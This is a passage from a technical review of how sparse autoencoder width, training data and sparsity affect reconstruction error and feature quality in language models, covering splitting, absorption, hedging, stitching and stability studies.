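Most layers have SAEs at only two widths: 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the smaller model, and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger. Two widths are enough to estimate a slope, but not to tell whether the error is levelling off. Only six layers had enough widths to estimate an error floor. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors.

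Those six layers also show that a slope can mislead when the formula omits the error floor. At three layers of the 2B model, formulas without a floor gave exponents ranging from 0.23 down to 0.12, which suggested that width helped much less at some layers than at others. These differences came from differences in the floor. With a floor included, all three exponents were between 0.38 and 0.40, so about six times as many latents halve the removable error at each layer.

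Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial sets of activations so they could vary curvature and intrinsic dimension independently, since the two tend to vary together in real models. They trained TopK SAEs on each set with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096. Among the curved sets with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the greatest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat sets almost without error.

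This experiment supports a causal role for both properties, at least in simple cases. It does not prove that curvature sets a permanent limit, because a wide enough dictionary could include a direction for every point on a curved surface. The team concludes that, at the sizes people can train, extra width only slowly reduces the error curvature causes.

The Gemma results may also understate how much width reduces error. Google DeepMind trained the SAEs with a million latents on 16 billion tokens. If the data needed to train Gemma SAEs fully grows with width at the same rate as for GPT-4 SAEs, they would have needed about 60 billion. Undertraining wide SAEs leaves their error higher than it would be with full training, which flattens the curve and can raise the estimated error floor.

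### The "dark matter" that SAEs miss

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the variance that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and tried to predict each reconstruction error from the original activation with a linear map. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A linear formula predicted the size of the error more accurately, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation.

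If a linear map can recover much of the error, the SAE must be mostly missing some large subspaces of the activations. The map splits the error into a linear part, which it predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. At the middle layers with the most SAEs, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as width grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the fitted curve for the total error was $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Widening from 16,000 latents to a million reduced the error from about 31% of the variance to 22%. The nonlinear part of the error was about 12% of the variance at every width, so all of the improvement came from the linear part. If both trends continued, an infinitely wide SAE would still miss 18.6% of the variance, about two-thirds of it nonlinear.

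Engels and colleagues suspect that the features an SAE has not yet learned are in the linear part of its error, because that part shrinks as the dictionary grows. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the ones trained on nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents than the ones trained on linear error. But when they inserted reconstructions into the model, the nonlinear error still damaged predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

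The tokens that an SAE with 16,000 latents reconstructed badly were usually also among the worst for an SAE with a million latents. This is evidence against the idea that difficult tokens only need rarer latents, at least at these widths.

The team also tried two remedies that did not involve adding latents. A slower, more accurate way of choosing the active latents reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced it more, so some of the missing information may be easier to capture before later layers transform it. The main results on width come from the same Gemma Scope SAEs that Zaher and colleagues used, so undertraining could affect these results too.

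### How short training hides the benefit of width

How much data a wide dictionary needs depends on how varied the data is. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on the middle of Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 32 active latents. They fixed the total number of activations each SAE processed and varied how many were distinct. SAEs with fewer distinct activations went through the same set more times, up to 128.

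Repeating activations helps an SAE learn features that are already in the set, but it can't add missing ones. If a feature appeared on one token in 10 million and tokens were independent, a set of 20 million tokens would have a 14% chance of not containing it. Reconstruction improved quickly as the number of distinct activations grew, then plateaued. The second column below gives the range of distinct activations in which each width reached that plateau, when the SAE processed 1.28 billion activations in total. The other columns give the best result for a short and a long training run.

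| Width | Distinct activations needed | Variance explained, 128 million processed | Variance explained, 1.28 billion processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 20–40 million | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| 32K | 40–80 million | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| 64K | 80–160 million | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| 128K | 160–320 million | 67.3% | 72.0% |

Each doubling of the width doubled the number of distinct activations needed to reach the plateau. Extending this trend to 16.8 million latents gives 20 to 40 billion activations, close to the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used for its GPT-4 autoencoder. However, a dictionary of that size is 128 times wider than any in the study. For the smaller dictionaries, replaying a set just large enough to reach the plateau cut the number of stored activations by a factor of 8 to 64, with little loss of quality.

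The last two columns matter more for the dispute about width. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents increased the variance explained by 3.4 percentage points in the short runs and 6.7 in the long runs. A study that gives every dictionary the same small training budget can understate the benefit of wider ones by half.

Koriagin and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that levels off at 76% of the variance explained, leaving an error floor of 0.24. This is fairly close to the floors of 0.199 for GPT-4 and 0.186 for Gemma 2 9B, given that the models, layers and sparsity differ. The fits differ much more in how fast the error above the floor falls. Halving it takes about 4 times as many latents in the Llama fit, 9 times in the Gemma fit and 71 times in the GPT-4 law. Part of this gap may come from the fitting, because a higher estimated floor leaves less error for width to remove, and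 the remainder then seems to fall faster. Over a limited range of widths, a curve with a high floor and a fast decline can be hard to distinguish from one that falls more slowly to a lower floor, so predictions for dictionaries hundreds of times wider are uncertain.

### How very large activations distort the score

All of these studies express error as a share of the activations' variance, which can be misleading when a few activations are enormous. Language models often produce extreme values in a few coordinates at particular tokens, such as the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values concentrated 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten models.

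When one direction accounts for most of the variance in a model's activations, an SAE can get an excellent score by reconstructing that direction. If the direction accounts for 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it exactly but misses 30% of the remaining variance has a reported error of only 0.3%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

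The same direction also distorts rankings of latents by importance. Different training runs rebuilt the direction from different groups of latents, whose other components cancelled out. Removing one of these latents broke the cancellation and damaged the model's predictions, which made the latent look important. In five of the models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 latents that seemed most important had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

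Widening the dictionary did not solve this problem. In GPT-2 small, doubling the width left the number of latents involved almost unchanged, at about 64. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards did help. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error in all other directions by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

Most of this distortion is probably absent from the scaling results above. OpenAI's team scaled every activation to the same length before training. For one of its GPT-2 dictionaries, on raw activations, the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total error, but on scaled activations it was only 1.03 times the total. The two errors were also nearly equal in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The median ratio was higher in newer releases, at 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and almost 99 in Qwen-Scope.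 But Qwen's team had excluded extreme activations during training, and excluding them from the test too lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

Comparisons of variance explained between models also need care. A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, compared SAEs with eight active latents on two small Pythia models. The SAEs explained 81% of the variance in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, but inserting their reconstructions increased prediction loss by 66% and 77%, respectively. These SAEs had trained on only 10 million tokens. In a later test with 32 active latents and ten times as much training, the reconstructions damaged the larger model's predictions less than the smaller one's, so short training explains at least part of the mismatch.

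### A perfect score without any features

Even an undistorted error score does not show what the latents represent. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent would have no reconstruction error, but it would also have no interesting structure. Gao and colleagues note that, with their initialization, such a TopK SAE is already optimal before training.

Reconstruction error would also fall smoothly as a finite version of this meaningless dictionary widened. Suppose that the directions of the activations form a smooth set with $D$ dimensions, and that $n$ latents are spread evenly over it. The distance from an activation's direction to the nearest latent shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/D}$, so the squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/D}$. With $D = 12$, the squared error shrinks as $n^{-0.167}$, almost the same rate as the removable error in the GPT-4 law with 32 active latents.

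If each latent in a dictionary stood for a small region of activation space, doubling the width would only make the regions smaller. Reconstruction error can therefore fall as a smooth power law whether the extra latents represent new features or only divide the space more finely.

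## What changes when the same activations get a wider dictionary

Several teams have trained dictionaries of different widths on the same model and compared their latents. A wider dictionary has latents for concepts the narrower one lacks, and it replaces some general latents with more specific ones.

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had their own latents in the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation centred on the concept.

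Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the one with 34 million latents missed some. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The likely reason is that some boroughs seldom appear in text. The team ran the same test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and counted how often each name occurred in data similar to the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In each dictionary, a concept was as likely as not to have a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that still fired. The widest dictionary had about 12 million such latents, so that frequency was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens.

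Templeton and colleagues speculate that this pattern comes from Zipf's law, which holds that the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with $N$ working latents covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Doubling the number of working latents would then halve the frequency of the rarest concept covered.

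By this rule, learning a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion working latents. At 4,096 dimensions, that dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights. If learning each concept also requires a fixed number of examples, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would then take about 83 times as much data and roughly 7,000 times as much compute. The tokens needed to finish training the GPT-4 SAEs grew more slowly than the number of latents, but that result concerned average error, which rare concepts hardly affect.

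Nobody has measured how many latents full coverage would take. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude itself. Researchers outside Anthropic made rougher guesses. One squared the residual stream's dimension to get 67 million features. Another got 500 million by supposing that the model had memorised 6 billion bits of information, at 12 bits per feature. Both assumed a model with about 70 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's size.

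An SAE can represent a concept without a dedicated latent by combining broader ones. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. An SAE might represent a London borough in the same way. The 60% figure is therefore evidence that the dictionary lacks dedicated latents for some boroughs, but not that its reconstructions lose the information about which borough the text discusses.

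In another check, a reader outside Anthropic used the paper's listed examples of safety-related latents to see whether latents found in one dictionary reappear in a wider one. Of 22 examples from the 1-million-latent dictionary, 7 had a related latent among the examples from the 34-million-latent dictionary. This is weak evidence that the other 15 disappeared, because the paper did not list every safety-related latent the team had found. Someone with access to both dictionaries could settle the question by searching the wider one for the closest match to each of the 22.

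### How latents split

The best-studied case of feature splitting involves base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found it in a one-layer transformer. Their dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The one with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

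Two of the three features were easy to interpret, since one fired more on letters and the other more on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

These divisions correspond to differences in what the model predicts. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another digit, and the digit latent promoted digits as the next token much less than the letter latent did. Similarly, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing promoted general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a version specific to machine learning, found in a wider dictionary, promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

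Splitting also occurs in large models. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco latent in their narrowest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the widest. Increasing the width also added a subject. The two wider dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the nearest latents in the narrowest one were unrelated to earthquakes.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A narrow dictionary cannot give each member of a cluster its own latent, so it covers the cluster with fewer, more general ones. On this view, splitting is progress towards the model's own features and should eventually stop. But when the researchers traced latents across widths, they found that latents merged as well as split, so a latent in a wider dictionary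 could descend from several in a narrower one, and the latents did not form a tree.

### Stitching dictionaries together

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE stitching, a method for distinguishing new latents from reworked ones. It moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. The researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

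Adding a latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one should reduce the error if the narrower SAE lacks the information that the latent carries. If it already has that information, adding the latent counts it twice. For example, if the narrower SAE exactly reconstructs an activation $2d$, where $d$ has length one, adding a latent that contributes another $2d$ changes the reconstruction to $4d$ and raises the squared error from 0 to 4.

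Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the team compared decoder directions instead. For each latent in the wider SAE, they found the most similar direction in the narrower one, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, they called a latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They supported this cutoff by adding latents one at a time from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE. Latents below the cutoff tended to reduce the error, while many of those above it increased it.

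Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel, compared with the team's rough figure of 35% for wider SAEs in general. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latent in the narrower SAE was only about 0.3. Both SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately when this latent was active, but the narrower SAE's error rose twice as much.

The team turned a narrow SAE into a wider one by first adding the novel latents, then swapping groups of old latents for the reconstruction latents that resembled them. Both steps reduced error on average as the team went from 768 to 12,288 latents in four stages. Adding novel latents increased the number active on each token, while the swaps usually decreased it, because reconstruction latents mostly represent information the narrow SAE already captured, using fewer active latents.

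The shares depend on the cutoff. The team set it at 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in one model and as a reconstruction latent in the other. A combination of the narrow SAE's latents can also be misclassified as novel. An equal sum of two perpendicular latents has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. An equal sum of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing that the narrow SAE lacks.

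The GPT-2 SAEs all trained on 300 million tokens, regardless of width. The first doubling of width reduced squared error by 18% and the last by 6%. Wider dictionaries need more training data, so the 6% figure probably understates how much the extra latents could have reduced the error.

### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A wider SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. Sparsity favours the combinations, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, even though the model has only six features.

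To find out whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They applied it to the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and about four of them were active for each latent of the first SAE.

Many of the decompositions were easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

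To test these descriptions, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the ones for a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were latents chosen at random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. A comparison with a narrower SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations gives stronger evidence. The meta-latents had similar directions to that SAE's latents, and replacing their directions with the closest matches made reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary can therefore be approximated by adding up latents from a narrow one.

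However, the approximation is loose, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which a model may well need to represent facts specific to Einstein. Related concepts would also share parts if they simply had similar directions. The meta-SAE therefore shows that wide latents have common structure, but not that the model builds Einstein out of the listed parts.

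### Why no single width gives a definitive list

Leask and colleagues conclude from these results that no single SAE width yields canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Stitching shows that narrow SAEs are incomplete, and meta-SAEs show that latents in wide SAEs are often combinations of simpler features.

A width somewhere in between is unlikely to avoid both problems, because they appear together in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The San Francisco latent had already split at 4 million latents, and 40% of the London boroughs still had no latent at 34 million. Rarer concepts need a wider dictionary to get a latent, and a dictionary wide enough for them will usually have split common concepts many times.

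The argument does not rule out canonical units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist, and their results concern SAEs trained with current methods. A different training method might give rare concepts their own latents without splitting common ones. The study also covered only two language models and no SAEs as wide as those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

They advise training SAEs of several widths and keeping whichever works best for the task, but they offer no rule for predicting which width that will be. Trying several widths also doesn't assure an auditor that any of the dictionaries is complete.

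### Training the same width twice

Canonical units would also have to be unique, so two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

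Two SAEs with 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the others.

Unshared latents tended to get lower interpretability scores, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A concept can therefore be missing from a dictionary because of the random initialization, and training again at the same width might recover it.

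On Pythia, wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they get wider. But longer training increased the overlap, and wide SAEs need more training than narrow ones. If SAEs of every width were trained on the same 8 billion tokens, part of the decline may be due to undertraining of the wider ones.

If retraining alone replaces most of the latents, many of the "novel" latents that stitching identifies in a wider SAE could be differences between runs rather than effects of width. This effect is probably small in the GPT-2 experiments. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose report that earlier studies of such SAEs on GPT-2 found over 90% of latents in both runs. Differences of under 10% between runs could not explain why 43% of latents were novel. For TopK SAEs, a comparison across widths needs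 a control in which the width stays the same.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and, for each latent in one run, counted how many of the others contained a close match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in 5% or fewer. The type of encoder made a large difference:

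| Encoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

Longer training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

The unstable latents were less important. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". The team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for how rarely they fire, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

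As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run, and they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, spreading 80 through the whole space and confining the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe a crowded plane about equally well. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, though it does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

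This is less damaging to SAEs than the overlap figures suggest, because two runs may find the same important regions of activation space and differ only in how they divide some of them. Measuring stability also provides a check that scoring latents' descriptions does not. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable latents, yet automated tests still rated many of their descriptions highly.

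Training several SAEs can also be an alternative to using a wider dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE of the same width and had fewer unstable latents.

### Sets of latents that change with context

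An SAE can also be unstable from one sentence to the next. If its latents represent separate properties, adding a property to a description should activate more latents and leave the existing ones active. For example, the latents that fire on "shovel" should still fire on that word in "yellow shovel".

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns and recorded which of the latents that fired on the noun alone still fired. The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of these latents, and more adjectives switched off more. When they instead built artificial activations by adding up known directions, wide enough SAEs kept nearly all the expected latents.

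In the SAE that the team studied most closely, about 80% of the lost latents that had fired at earlier points in the model were just below the firing threshold on the noun. Small changes in the activation had pushed them there. Feature absorption, where a latent for "yellow shovel" takes over from the one for "shovel", may not explain the loss, because losses were broadly similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers designed to reduce absorption.

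Some of these changes may come from the model itself, because it can process "shovel" differently after reading "yellow". If the model stops using a property, the SAE should stop reporting it. Some losses are also unavoidable in TopK SAEs, because the number of active latents is fixed and each new one displaces another. Bolik and colleagues compared prompts rather than dictionary widths, so their results do not show whether widening makes the problem better or worse. They do weaken the case for treating the active latents as a complete list of what the model represents about a word, even when each latent has a clear description.

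### Different widths as levels of detail

Dictionaries of different widths may describe the same activations at different levels of detail, like maps drawn at different scales. On this more favourable view, the lack of a single correct width is not a defect. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a narrow dictionary could serve as a "summary" of a model's features. They recommended starting with general latents and moving to specific ones, as they had done with base64.

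If that is right, the specific latents should together cover what the general one covered. The base64 latents do, and latents for days of the week in GPT-2 apparently do too. The 768-latent SAE has a single latent for days of the week, while the 49,152-latent SAE has a separate one for each day. The direction of the general latent is close to the average of the seven specific ones, as expected if it summarizes them. Under the map analogy, a narrow dictionary can also omit rare subjects such as earthquakes, just as a national map omits villages.

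The comparison to cities and districts fits less well where latents merge. A district belongs to one city, but a latent for blue squares belongs equally under "blue" and "square", and latents in wider dictionaries often have several parents. Levels of detail should also be the same each time an SAE is trained, but for TopK SAEs this is only partly true. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the regions are more reproducible than the divisions within them, so a researcher can be more confident that a general latent has split than about which particular latents it has split into.

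A wider dictionary also doesn't reliably keep the general latent alongside the specific ones. Bricken and colleagues first noticed the base64 split because what they thought was the base64 latent failed to fire on some base64 strings. Absorption can leave similar gaps, because the code is sparser when a specific latent also represents the general feature and the general latent stays off. Someone who monitors a model with a single general latent could therefore miss more cases after moving to a wider dictionary, even though the dictionary as a whole represents more.

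The levels-of-detail view is most useful to someone who already knows which subject to examine and can compare several widths. The stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues also partly support it, because more than half of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had a close match in the SAE half as wide. The view is less useful to someone who needs a complete inventory, because some London boroughs had no latent even at the finest level anyone had trained.

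## What theory and synthetic data predict for extra latents

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so when a latent splits, researchers cannot check whether the new latents match those features better than the old one did. They can make this check with synthetic data. They choose a set of feature directions, add them up to make artificial activations, train an SAE on those, and compare its latents with the original directions. Theorists can also work out, without training an SAE, which dictionary would minimise the loss.

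### Why a general latent stops firing

Simple arithmetic explains feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses the example of the word "short". Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", where both are unit vectors and perpendicular to each other. Since "short" starts with S, $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$. In this simplified model, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and just $f_1$ on other words that start with S.

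| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1: encoder, decoder | $f_1$, $f_1$ | $f_1 - f_2$, $f_1$ |
| Latent 2: encoder, decoder | $f_2$, $f_2$ | $f_2$, $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Values on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | $f_1 + f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the absorbed one uses one latent for "short" instead of two. Suppose 5% of tokens are "short" and another 20% are other S words. The faithful dictionary then averages $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ active latents per token, and the absorbed one averages 0.25. The L1 penalty is also lower for the absorbed dictionary, even if it is weighted by the length of the decoder direction. That length is 1.41 for $f_1 + f_2$, so the weighted penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Either way, training favours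 the dictionary whose "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a rarer feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption can also be partial. When the rarer feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. SAEs without an L1 penalty, such as BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active latents across a batch, are also affected because absorption frees a latent to reconstruct something else.

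### Absorption in real SAEs

One of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the general latent normally would, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. When Chanin and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn, the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed its "starts with S" component, setting the latent to zero had hardly any effect.

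To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the activation. They counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, every latent for that letter was inactive, and one other latent clearly carried the letter information. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

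The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of open ones. Rates were higher in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at lower L0. They also varied widely between letters, so a single percentage for each width would mean little. The team considers its measure conservative because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter information.

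The wider SAE was also worse for controlling the model. When the team switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter, the model's answer changed more reliably with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. This comparison covers only two widths and one spelling task.

Ordinary splitting doesn't always cause this problem. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lowercase L, which together still detected the letter. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent's description still looks convincing, and the cases it misses are scattered among latents that seem to be about something else.

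### Why narrow dictionaries mix features

Narrowing the dictionary causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features tends to blend correlated features. They call this hedging because the SAE reconstructs several features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

Suppose that an SAE has a single latent, that 30% of activations are $f_1$, that 10% are $f_1 + f_2$ and that the rest are zero. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ misses $f_2$ whenever it appears, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards $f_2$ reduces the error to 0.07. Training therefore produces the tilted latent, even though it doesn't reconstruct any nonzero input exactly. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent instead gains a negative component of $f_2$.

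To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. As a control, they also continued training the original SAEs on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what they would expect by chance.

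Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, the team added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to represent style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most in response represented "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link style sheets.

Adding a latent can also make existing latents cleaner, a benefit that lists of newly covered concepts leave out. But absorption gets worse as dictionaries widen, so choosing a width means trading off these two effects.

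### What surplus latents do

In toy models with synthetic data, when a dictionary has more latents than there are features, the surplus latents become combinations of features, become duplicates or die.

The L1 penalty explains combined latents such as the blue-square latent in Leask and colleagues' example. Representing a blue square with two latents, each with value 1, gives a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41. Chanin and colleagues credit Demian Till with describing this problem in 2024.

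Duplicate latents are possible because the L1 penalty barely discourages them. Two latents with the same direction and a value of 1 each incur the same penalty as one latent with a value of 2. TopK discourages duplicates more because each one takes up one of the limited places for active latents.

In a toy model, a researcher can see when the dictionary has more latents than there are true features. This is harder in a language model, where a latent for a real but rare feature and a latent for a common combination of features may both be easy to describe and both reduce reconstruction error.

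### How the wrong L0 mixes features at any width

A dictionary of the right width can still learn the wrong features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with five latents on data made from five features, of which two were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started at the correct solution, but training moved it away, and four of its latents took on part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the others.

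The cause resembles hedging. When too few latents can fire, the SAE must leave out some of the features present, and blended latents let it recover part of what it would otherwise miss. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The researchers point out that choosing between the two by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

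Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct. Setting it too low affected every latent.

The true L0 of a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the overlap between decoder directions and activations as a substitute. A clean latent's decoder direction should overlap little with most activations, while a blended latent's overlaps with many. They measured this overlap in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and it rose sharply once they lowered L0 below around 200. Classifiers using a few latents also worked best near that L0. Many open SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

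This makes the scaling curves harder to interpret, because the GPT-4 law's predictions for 32 active latents could partly reflect wider dictionaries getting better at blending features. But an L0 of 200 may not be right for other models, or even for every latent in one model. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

### When one curved feature uses up the latents

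Extra latents may also go to features that already have some. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. If feature $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the best SAE with $N$ latents minimises

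$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$ when it is present.

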